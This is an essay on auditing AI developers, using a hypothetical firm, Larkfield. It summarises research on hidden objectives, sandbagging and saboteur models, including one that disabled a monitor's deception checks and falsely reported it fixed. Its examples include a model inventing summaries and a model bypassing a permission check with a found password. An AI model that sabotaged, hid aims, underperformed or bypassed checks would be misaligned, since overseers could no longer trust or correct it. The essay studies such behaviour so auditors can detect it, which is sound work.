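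Larkfield should retire a test when the submissions run out, when the trainers have seen its prompts, or when a search finds its files in the training data. A test may also need to be retired because it is old or has become too easy. Weidinger and colleagues warn that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life" because they may end up in AI training data, and recommend regularly reviewing adversarial prompts. Google notes that very capable models score close to 99% on some public safety benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress.

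Replacing a test makes it harder to compare models over time. Google DeepMind updates its query sets and improves its evaluations, and warns that new scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. Larkfield could run each new test on its previous model as well, so that the two models can be compared. It could then give the old test to the training team as a development evaluation.

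### Three messages about the same fault

The audit team also has to decide what to tell the trainers when a model fails. Suppose Larkfield's audit has 500 scenarios, 100 for each of five kinds of task, and the company allows deception in at most 5% of the scenarios of each kind. The model does well on four kinds. In the fifth, a user asks for a summary of a document that won't open, and the model invents one in 40 of the 100 scenarios.

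If the auditors sent the trainers the 40 transcripts, the trainers would quickly see that the model received an error message each time and wrote a summary anyway. They might then find a grader that rewarded fluent summaries without checking whether the document had opened. But the auditors could no longer use those 40 prompts to test the repair. The other 60 would be a poor replacement because the model was already honest on them, so honest answers in a second round would be almost no evidence that the repair had worked.

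Alternatively, the auditors could name only the category of fault, such as claiming to have read documents that the model couldn't open. The trainers would have to write their own scenarios to reproduce the problem, which might take a week instead of a day. They might test missing files when the fault mostly occurs with password-protected ones, and so repair only part of it. The audit prompts would remain secret, but the trainers would know what the next audit is likely to cover. The auditors should therefore add related cases to the second round, such as a web page that fails to load.

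The shortest message, "fail", reveals the least about the test, but the trainers wouldn't know which of the five kinds of task to look at. They might train the model more heavily against deception in general, or submit another checkpoint and hope it passes. Each guess would use up a submission, and the grader that caused the fault might keep rewarding invented summaries.

| Message to the trainers | Help with repair | Damage to the test |
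|---|---|---|
| The 40 transcripts | High: the trainers can see what triggers the fault | High: the most informative prompts are no longer secret |
| The category of fault | Moderate: the trainers must reproduce the fault themselves | Low: the prompts stay secret, but the topic does not |
| Only "fail" | Very low: the trainers must guess what went wrong | Very low for each message, but guessing uses up submissions |

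Naming the category is probably the best default. It is also a reasonable reading of Google's "high-level insights". But if the trainers can't reproduce the fault, they may need to see transcripts. Larkfield can prepare for this before the audit begins.

The auditors would randomly divide the 100 document scenarios into an open half and a sealed half, then run the model on both. About 20 of the 40 failures should fall in each half. The trainers could see the transcripts from the open half if they needed them, and the auditors would keep the sealed half for the second round.

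Comparing the two halves would also help show whether the repair had worked. If the new model invents no summaries in the open half but 15 in the sealed half, it has probably learned to handle the prompts the trainers saw and little else. If it invents none in either half, the repair is more likely to have worked. But the halves share an author and a style, so the auditors should add some scenarios that look different.

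This approach makes the second round less precise. If a model invents no summaries in 100 sealed scenarios, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that it invents them less than 3% of the time. With 50 scenarios, they could rule out only rates above about 6%, which isn't enough to show that the model meets Larkfield's 5% limit. They would need at least 59 sealed scenarios with no invented summaries, so they should write more than 100 at the start if they expect to share some of them.

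## What auditors need to see of the training

Larkfield's auditors need access to the training records, even though its trainers see little of the audit. The firewall exists to keep the training team from shaping the verdict. If auditors can't open the records, they have to rely on whatever the training team chooses to tell them, and the team regains much of its influence over the verdict.

Auditors without the list of training tasks would also have to look for faults almost at random. Suppose one batch of Larkfield's training tasks involved a particular accounting program, and a bad grader in that batch taught the model to invent figures. If the program comes up in one in 10,000 ordinary requests, an audit of 2,000 typical requests has about an 18% chance of including it. An auditor with the list could read the grader or write 20 prompts about that program.

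An auditor with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can examine a system much more closely with white-box access to its weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documents and internal test results behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. It also notes that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system.

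### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) gives some idea of how much access matters. It describes a game in which one team deliberately trained a fault into a model and four other teams tried to find it. The first team worked behind a strict information barrier. The auditors knew the model had a fault, but not what it was or how the model had acquired it.

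The fault involved reward models, which are graders that imitate human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

The researchers held out the other five behaviours as a check, and the finished model exploited errors it had never practised exploiting. Nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models favour them, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models rather than 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted this aim, so the researchers also trained it never to admit it.

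Three of the auditing teams had the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data. The fourth could only query the model. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list the 52 behaviours.

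The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only query access failed. The successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors in that data or prompt the model for everything it had learned about them. On the best-performing team, one researcher found the data in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

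Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance it would be the query-only team. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which mattered more. How the other three teams succeeded is better evidence, and it suggests that the data mattered more.

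### Whether the training data gave the answer away

One objection is that the game was too easy for anyone who could search the training data, because the data contained a written description of the fault. Anthropic's follow-up supports this. The researchers tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, using the same phrase about "potentially concerning behaviors" that the best team had given the model. The search found the documents about reward models just as well as the sparse autoencoder had. A company that accidentally rewards bad behaviour is unlikely to have a written description of the mistake, and Anthropic concedes that real faults may not trace back to a small part of the data.

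The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom. When they searched the data for a chocolate omelette recipe, they found only other recipes. But the autoencoder showed that features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe, and switching those features on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Access to the weights helped the researchers decide which data to read, so each kind of access may be more useful to auditors who also have the other.

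Access to the data didn't make the game easy, at least for AI auditors. Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings won 42% of the time. Search and interpretability tools were again key to winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the scores. But the agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't.

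The best support for the objection comes from a larger set of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess to it. Before that last step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%.

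The difference persisted after the models were trained not to confess. With its best tool, an AI auditor identified the behaviour in about 85% of attempts on document-trained models. It averaged 58% across all 56 models, which implies about 31% for those trained on demonstrations. Anthropic's 2025 model had learned about reward models from documents, so it was probably easier to audit than a model whose fault arose from ordinary rewards.

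This makes the game weaker evidence of how often an audit with data access would succeed. It is less of a reason to withhold the data from auditors, because training records contain other clues. For example, an auditor who reads a grader's code can see that it gives full marks to invented summaries, even if nobody has documented this. However, none of these experiments measured how often auditors find faults this way.

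*AuditBench* also gives mixed evidence on whether auditors need access to weights. The three best tools needed only black-box access, plus a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that used the models' internals raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on some of the document-trained models and made almost no difference on those trained on demonstrations. However, the auditor in these tests was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use good evidence from its tools. A skilled person might learn more from the same access.

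### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic's later exercise tested something closer to the audits the company runs before releases. Anthropic lists these audits among its current protections in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three models from it to sabotage that work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign models for comparison. They didn't train the saboteurs to evade an audit. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

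An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually noticed the other two misbehaving in individual conversations, but this evidence did not show in its overall summary or average scores, because even the benign models misbehaved in scattered ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Auditors therefore need the raw records, since a firewall that passed them only averages would have hidden two of the three saboteurs.

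Auditors also need to know where the company uses its models. The sabotaging models mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's own work, and Treutlein and colleagues note that such models should be hard to distinguish from benign ones without data from the relevant settings. But overt sabotage is visible in conversations, so this exercise is weak evidence on whether auditors also need the training data.

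### What five models can show

Someone who labelled the five models by tossing a coin would get them all right one time in 32, so Bowman's result is unlikely to be luck. But five models are too few to estimate well how often the audit would work. An auditor who catches only half of all saboteurs has a one in eight chance of catching all three. Even if the three were a random sample of overt saboteurs, with 95% confidence the result would rule out only detection rates below about 37%. Clearing two benign models would rule out only false alarm rates above about 78%. To show with the same confidence that the audit catches at least 90% of saboteurs, Anthropic would need 29 catches in a row.

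The three models were not a random sample, since they shared a base model and had similar training. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They also argue that released models misbehave less than the benign models in the exercise, so a saboteur would stand out more. Still, the sample better supports the modest claim in their title, that an audit *can* catch an overt saboteur. They acknowledge that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it recognized the audit and behaved well during it.

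Auditors have done much worse against models built to fool them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internals, the auditors had caught one of the two, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three, which had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, counting those in an earlier practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

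These auditors had the weights but didn't know how the models had been trained. Training records would probably have settled the question, since the other team had trained two models directly to underperform, but a developer's records would rarely be so clear.

Redwood Research argues that success in an auditing game doesn't show that an audit would catch a problem in the model a company is about to release. A bigger sample wouldn't answer this objection, because researchers choose the faults they plant, whereas a real fault would arise by accident and might take a form nobody thought to plant.

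The form a fault takes can strongly affect whether an audit finds it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in 163 models. It did best on racial bias, worse on gender and worst on age. When it used black-box tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model put its bias into words. An audit with a good record on faults that models talk about could therefore do badly on a fault that a model never mentions.

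Redwood's objection seems right, but the games can still expose a bad audit, because an audit that misses an easy planted fault is unlikely to catch a harder one. Larkfield could make the test more relevant by having someone outside the audit team plant faults in copies of the release candidate and mix those copies in with the ordinary checkpoints, although this would still only test whether the audit catches planted faults.

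A model that recognizes an audit can behave well until the audit is over. Training records give auditors a different kind of evidence, because the model's behavior during the audit doesn't change the record of what the company rewarded, provided the model didn't help write that record.

### Levels of access and their security risks

Gomez and colleagues divide the information that internal auditors might need into four types and weigh the security risk of each. The table applies their scheme to Larkfield.

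| Type of information | Examples at Larkfield | Security risk | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, safety policies | Low | They can't tell who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Instructions for reviewing graders, test methods, system documentation | Moderate: an attacker could learn how to get around a safeguard | They can check practice only against broad policies |
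| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, internal messages | Medium to high: these show where controls fail in practice | They can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether people follow it |
| Technical | Weights, training procedures, logs, test results | Highest: stolen weights could enable catastrophic harm | They can't give assurance about the model itself |

Structural information is the easiest case, and Gomez and colleagues favour unrestricted access to it, but it shows only what the company intends. To show why operational information matters, they cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Similarly, Larkfield's policy might require a second engineer to review every grader, while in practice the reviewers approve graders without reading them. Auditors would learn this only from interviews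 or messages.

Technical information is the hardest case, partly because the category is so broad. A thief would get much less from one grader than from the weights, which are the whole model. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the decisive evidence was a small part of the training data. Larkfield could therefore let its auditors freely search the graders and most of the training data, except data that is itself dangerous or private, and control the weights more tightly.

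Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to limit the risk without refusing access. One is tiered access, in which each auditor sees only what their role requires. Generalists read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists examine weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests under stricter conditions. Fewer people can leak the most sensitive material, but auditors may miss a fault that spans the tiers. At Larkfield, a generalist might know that every change to a grader needs a review but not see the changes, while a specialist sees a change but doesn't know the rule. Neither alone would notice a missing review, so at least one senior auditor should have access to both tiers.

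A clean room is a controlled environment where auditors can examine material but not take it away. The computers have no outside network connection, and the company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For the most sensitive items, auditors may have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. These restrictions make copying much harder, though auditors can still remember what they read, and they will slow down work that needs new software.

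The clean room also logs everything the auditors do, and anyone on the training team who saw their searches would learn what they are looking for. To protect the firewall, Larkfield should have security staff outside both teams run the room and keep the logs.

The last option is to give auditors access for a fixed period, with a cap on the number of queries. This limits how much anyone could extract through a dishonest auditor or a stolen account. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. A cap works well for a narrow question but badly for an open-ended search, such as one that pools the work of many AI auditors or needs thousands of test conversations. For Larkfield's own auditors, an expiry date that the company can renew would probably harm the audit less than a tight cap.

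Internal auditors already work inside the company's security perimeter, so a developer can show them material that it would hesitate to send to an outside assessor such as METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models.

If a company still withholds technical information, Gomez and colleagues recommend that its auditors offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. If Larkfield refused to show the auditors its graders, for example, their report should state that they tested how the model behaves but couldn't check what its training rewarded.

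## The three lines model applied to an AI developer

If Larkfield's auditors report that they couldn't check the graders, someone other than the person who refused them access should decide what to do about it. Many companies settle questions like this with the three lines model, which divides risk management among three groups. The first line does the company's work and manages the risks that work creates. The second line helps the first manage those risks, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

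### From banking to the 2020 version

Nobody knows exactly where the model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) mentions theories that it began in the military, in sport or in quality control. An international committee of banking supervisors suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started recommending it.

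In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed the three lines model. The survey excluded people unfamiliar with the model, so the true share was probably lower. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented it, and 96% of those at financial institutions did.

The best-known versions of the model come from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, which published one in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The 2020 version has four actors: the governing body (usually a board of directors), management, internal audit, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. The first and second lines are both part of management. The board delegates work to management and oversees internal audit, and both report to it. Internal audit is independent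 of management, but the two must communicate and coordinate their work.

The second line is part of management, so it can report to the chief executive. Larkfield's audit team, which tests models and reports to the chief executive, is therefore a second line at best, despite its name, and Larkfield doesn't yet have a third line.

### Why the board needs its own source

A board oversees the executives but gets most of its information from them. Its non-executive members are part-time and see little of the company's daily work. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk while the executives know much more about it. The executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

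Suppose Larkfield's chief executive tells the board that a new model "passed its safety audit". This could be true even if the audit team had serious doubts and asked for another month. The board is unlikely to ask about doubts it hasn't heard about. An internal auditor who reports to the board could read the audit team's original report and tell the board what the chief executive left out.

Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Many details weren't public when Schuett wrote, and he says it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed. The case is evidence that a board can lose confidence in what executives tell it, but weaker evidence that internal audit would solve the problem.

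### Placing a developer's staff in the three lines

Schuett puts the people who build models and products in the first line. The lowest level of responsibility for a risk lies with the project's lead researcher at a medium-sized research lab, and with the manager in charge of the product at a large technology company. Ultimate responsibility lies with an executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives because this can leave nobody clearly accountable.

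The second line is typically the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They write policies, give advice and training, and track measures such as the number of incidents. The third line is the internal audit team. Applied to Larkfield, with three internal auditors added, the model looks like this:

| Line | Who at Larkfield | What they do about a faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| First | The training team (150 people) | Find the fault, correct the grader and test the new model |
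| Second | The audit team (20 people) | Run held-out tests and challenge the training team's claim that the fault is gone |
| Third | Internal auditors (three people, reporting to the board) | Check whether the company reviews its graders as its policy requires, and whether the audit team's tests can support its conclusions |

Putting the audit team in the second line departs slightly from Schuett's advice. He says that existing technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work, but they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, so companies should arguably not give them this work. Larkfield would at least need to make challenging the training team a formal duty of the audit team. Otherwise the audit team's members might see themselves as researchers who publish findings and leave others to act on them.

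### Teams that are hard to place

A team's name is a poor guide to which line it belongs to. Schuett points out that a legal team is in the first line if it is responsible for making the company comply with the law, and in the second if it only gives advice. The same reasoning helps classify several arrangements common at AI developers.

The hardest case is an alignment team that both trains and evaluates models. Schuett's sample organization chart puts the head of alignment in the first line, under the chief scientific officer. If the team belongs there too, its tests are the first line checking its own work. The team may understand the model better than anyone else, and its tests are still useful, but they aren't an independent challenge. The company could move the evaluators into a separate group, but if both groups reported to the head of alignment, that person would still be judging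 training they were responsible for.

In the IIA's version, the second line both supports and challenges the first, so some help with training is legitimate second-line work. But evaluators will find it awkward to criticize a reward they recommended. Larkfield could let its auditors give general advice, such as how to test a grader, and have someone else audit any model whose rewards they helped design.

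A red team inside a product group belongs to the first line, however skilled or critical its members are, because it works for the manager who wants to ship the product. The same people could serve a different line if someone else commissioned the work. Schuett suggests that internal audit might engage a red team to find out whether the first two lines missed any important risks. That team might run the same attacks as one inside a product group, but its results would go to the board.

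A safety committee chaired by an executive is part of management, even if it includes people from outside the training team. It is in the second line if it only advises on risk, but if it approves releases, it is making management decisions, and internal audit should check how it makes them. Schuett says an ethics board could take on some third-line work, but only if it is organizationally independent of management, which a committee under an executive is not. If the chair is the chief scientific officer, who in his mapping holds ultimate responsibility for research risks, the case for placing the committee even in the second line is weak.

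### One release decision

Suppose Larkfield has corrected the grader that rewarded invented summaries and wants to release the retrained model on Friday. Besides the 5% limit on deception, company policy requires a new audit if anyone changes the model after testing.

The head of training is responsible for the risk that the model still invents summaries. Her team runs its own tests, finds invented summaries in 2% of them, describes the repair and proposes the release.

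The audit team then runs 100 sealed scenarios, and the model invents a summary in four of them. That is below the 5% limit, but a model with a true rate of 9% would produce four or fewer invented summaries about one time in 20. The auditors tell the chief executive that the result doesn't show that the model meets the limit. They recommend switching off the document feature until they can run a larger test, and the chief executive agrees.

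The internal auditors compare the records of the release with the policy rather than running the scenarios again. They find that the training team trained the model for three more days after the audit and that nobody tested the new version. They also find that the chief executive wrote in a paper for the board that the model passed, but left out the audit team's doubts. They report both problems to the board's audit committee.

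The audit team could not have reported the extra training, because nobody had told it that the model had changed. It had doubts of its own, but no direct way to tell the board about them. The third line added something other than a second round of testing. However, if the internal auditors had waited until their next annual review to look at the release, the untested model could already have been in use for months.

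### Model validation in banks

Banks have long separated building a model from checking it, although their models are usually much simpler than Larkfield's. A bank might use a model to estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. Before the bank relies on the model, staff who did not build it validate it, meaning they check that it works as expected and identify its limits.

For 15 years, the main US reference was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.) Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The regulators wrote that this depends on three things:

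- **Incentives.** Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. Their pay and appraisals should reward good, critical reviews.
- **Competence.** Validators need the technical skill to analyse the model and should know the business that uses it.
- **Influence.** Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and managers with enough standing to make sure that someone acts on them.

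A second line that lacks one of these conditions can look independent and still fail. Larkfield's audit team might have excellent engineers and no stake in the release but be so junior that the head of training ignores it. Or it might have a powerful leader but nobody who can read the grader code.

The 2011 guidance didn't treat independence as an end in itself. The regulators accepted that developers might be the best people to do some validation work, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. Larkfield could likewise accept an alignment team's tests of its own training as evidence, but have the audit team review them and run more tests.

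The guidance also separated validation from internal audit. Internal auditors were to assess whether validation was rigorous and whether validators had the right incentives to report problems, without repeating the validation. Any auditors who did validate models were not to help assess the overall system.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But it is shorter and looser, and it omits the earlier passages on validators' pay and on the authority of control staff to restrict a model's use. It also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organizes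 its risk staff.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they won't criticize a bank simply for not following it. They also exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope, calling these models novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. AI developers can therefore take ideas from the guidance, but they couldn't claim to meet it as a standard.

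The emphasis on rigour over structure also suits banks better than AI developers, because banks can often compare a model's predictions with what happened. For example, a trading model might estimate a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If losses exceed that estimate on ten of 250 trading days, rather than the expected two or three, the model is almost certainly wrong. Larkfield can count invented summaries, but it can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn whether its audit of severe risks was sound. Its board therefore has fewer outcomes to judge the audit by, and more reason to care who did it and whom they worked for.

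### What internal auditors would examine, and how often

An internal audit team can't examine everything at once, so it needs a plan, which the board approves. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audit subjects into three levels. The last column gives their suggestions on timing.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | How often to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | Yearly as a baseline; every three to six months after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in capability |
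| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | Moderately quickly | Yearly for stable controls; more often for those that change fastest |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Slowly | Yearly |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident procedures but had failed to fix the known vulnerabilities attackers used to get in.

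At the model level, if Larkfield's internal auditors designed and ran their own deception tests, they would duplicate the audit team's work, and the board would need someone else to assess whether that work was done well. The banking rule suggests that the internal auditors should instead examine the audit team's tests, for example by checking how the team estimated its detection rate or whether it changed the pass mark after seeing a result.

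Other industries normally audit high-risk areas every year, but AI developers move faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between annual audits. But a full audit takes weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, so quarterly audits would take up much of the safety team's time.

Gomez and colleagues suggest two ways to fill the gap. One is a rapid review, which gives a narrower assurance within six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. The other is continuous auditing, in which software checks a control all the time. At Larkfield, a program could compare every released model with the version the audit team tested, and alert the internal auditors if they differed. The program would have caught the extra three days of training before Friday. It wouldn't have caught the misleading board paper,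 because someone had to read the paper to see that it was misleading.

### Which developers have a third line

The large technology companies that own or fund AI developers generally have internal audit units. Schuett found this in company filings from 2022, including those of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent. But he found that these units often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. None of the companies mentioned the three lines model in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fact that Alphabet has an audit unit therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone in the unit checks how Google DeepMind tests its models.

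In 2022, listing on Nasdaq would not in itself have required a developer to adopt the three lines model either, because the exchange's governance requirements didn't explicitly mention it. All the big technology companies that Schuett considered were listed there.

The leading developers that Schuett looked at in 2024 did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. It was also unclear whether any had a central team for all kinds of risk. OpenAI, for example, had a team for catastrophic risks, and a council at Google DeepMind dealt mostly with the company's ethical principles.

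The internal teams promised under the White House accord will come close to a third line only if they can report freely to the planned board committees. If they answer to executives who can edit their reports, they will be a second line.

In Europe, Commitment 8 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to have their risk processes assessed and the results sent to the board. The code helps spell out what the EU's AI Act requires, though Schuett notes that the act itself has no rules on internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, the assessment must cover how a company identifies, prioritizes, mitigates, monitors and controls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The company must also document who is responsible for the assessment.

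The commitment provides for both an assessor and an overseer, which is the core of the relationship between internal audit and a board. But because Larkfield chooses the assessor, it might comply by giving the job to a team under its chief executive. The board would receive the results, but the chief executive would both set the assessors' budget and be in charge of the processes they were assessing.

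### Criticisms of the model

The three lines model was popular in banking, yet banks that used it still had scandals. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 critique Schuett summarizes, identified four weaknesses. People in the first line often gain more from profits than from reducing risk. The second line is often too close to the first line to stay independent, and may also lack the skill to challenge it. Internal audit depends on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors.

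Finding skilled auditors is a particular problem for AI developers, because someone who understands a new training method well enough to criticize it could probably get a job developing it. Schuett notes that few people seem to have expertise in both AI and internal audit, and recommends both teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI governance experts to audit.

Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of external auditors and government supervisors who work closely with internal audit. Leech and Hanlon (2016) and others developed an alternative with five "lines of assurance". In a 2018 study of the three lines model, Davies and Zhivitskaya reported the counterargument that extra lines would make it too complicated. They still considered the three lines model the most carefully worked-out system of its kind.

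Davies and Zhivitskaya also described how, when several people are in charge, nobody really is, a problem that more lines could make worse. Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each catch 80% of serious faults and their errors are independent. Only 0.8% of faults then get past all three. But if each group relaxes because it expects the others to catch what it misses, and each now catches only 40%, about 22% get through, slightly more than the 20% that one careful group would miss alone.

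The three lines' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Zhivitskaya warned in 2015 that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. If Larkfield's trainers left a grader off the list they gave the audit team, and the internal auditors worked from the same list, all three lines would miss it. A firewall that lets auditors search the training records themselves reduces this risk.

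Critics also object to the cost and bureaucracy of internal audit. Schuett accepts that it would slow some releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks internal auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. He replies that rushing can also be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, though internal auditors who examine risk processes might not have prevented those mistakes.

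Schuett's broader reply is that most of these problems come from how companies set up the model and don't discredit the model itself. This is reasonable but hard to test, because a defender can blame almost any failure on poor implementation. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, and only somewhat better evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the perceived decline may not have been real.

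Without better studies, Larkfield's board could at least record how often the audit team's objections change a model or a release. The 2011 banking guidance suggested judging validators' influence by how often their work had led the bank to change a model or its use. If Larkfield's audit team raised 30 objections in two years and none of them changed anything, the board should ask whether the objections were poor or the training team was ignoring good ones.

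## Reporting lines and the power to stop a release

Larkfield's board can't ask why the auditors' 30 objections changed nothing unless it knows the auditors raised them. A reporting line is the chain of people who pass an auditor's findings up the organization and handle the auditor's appraisal and pay. Companies often describe a reporting line by where it ends, as in "the audit team reports to the board", which can mean anything from giving an annual slide presentation to having the power to stop a launch.

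### Four powers a reporting line can carry

The first power is to be heard by the board. Larkfield's head of audit has this power if she can report a finding to the directors without an executive rewriting it, even if the directors then do nothing.

The second power is to publish a finding or escalate it without permission. An auditor might send a report to a director or a regulator, or insist that the finding appear in the system card. This matters most when the report criticizes the person who would normally receive it.

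The third is to delay a release. An auditor who can only advise has to persuade the executives before the launch date, but if the auditor can impose a delay, the executives have to make the case for going ahead.

The fourth is the power to appoint, pay and dismiss the auditor. It belongs to whoever the auditor reports to, and it affects how freely the auditor uses the other three.

The power to delay a release has drawbacks, because audit results are sometimes wrong. An absolute veto would have blocked the 40 sound models that Larkfield's test wrongly flagged in the earlier example. A temporary hold gives the company time to investigate, but it shouldn't end automatically when a second test comes back clean, because the first failure is still evidence against the model.

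### One finding, two routes

Suppose Larkfield is four days from releasing its next model, which can operate a customer's office software. The audit team has run 200 scenarios in which a permission check blocks the model's task. In six of them, the model got around the check with a password it found in someone else's file. That rate of 3% is above Larkfield's limit of 2%.

The result is worrying but inconclusive, so someone has to decide how to interpret it. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would fail six or more of the 200 scenarios about one time in five.

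In the first version of Larkfield, the auditors report to the head of research, who also manages the trainers. She reads the six transcripts and objects that in four of them the password was in a file that no real customer would leave open. The auditors drop those four scenarios. The rate falls to two in 196, or about 1%, and the report to the chief executive describes the model as within the limit. He approves the release, and the board later reads that the model passed.

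The head of research may be right about the four scenarios, and nobody has lied. But she was responsible for the model and chose which scenarios to question after seeing which ones it had failed. She didn't check whether any of the other 194 were unrealistically easy. If the lead auditor disagrees, the only person to appeal to is the one who sets the auditor's bonus.

In the second version, the lead auditor reports to a committee of the board, and sends the same report to the committee and the head of research on the same day. The head of research raises the same objection, but the committee reads it alongside the original count. The committee holds the release for ten days and asks an engineer from outside both teams to judge whether all 200 scenarios are realistic, without telling him which ones the model failed. If he rejects the same four, the objection is much more convincing, but if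 he accepts them, the trainers have a fault to fix.

The second route is slower and gives the decision to people who know less about the model. A committee that meets quarterly can't decide on a release four days away, so Larkfield would need to let the committee's chair or the lead auditor impose a short hold between meetings. The directors may also struggle to follow a technical argument and defer to the chief executive anyway.

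### What research on corporate auditors found

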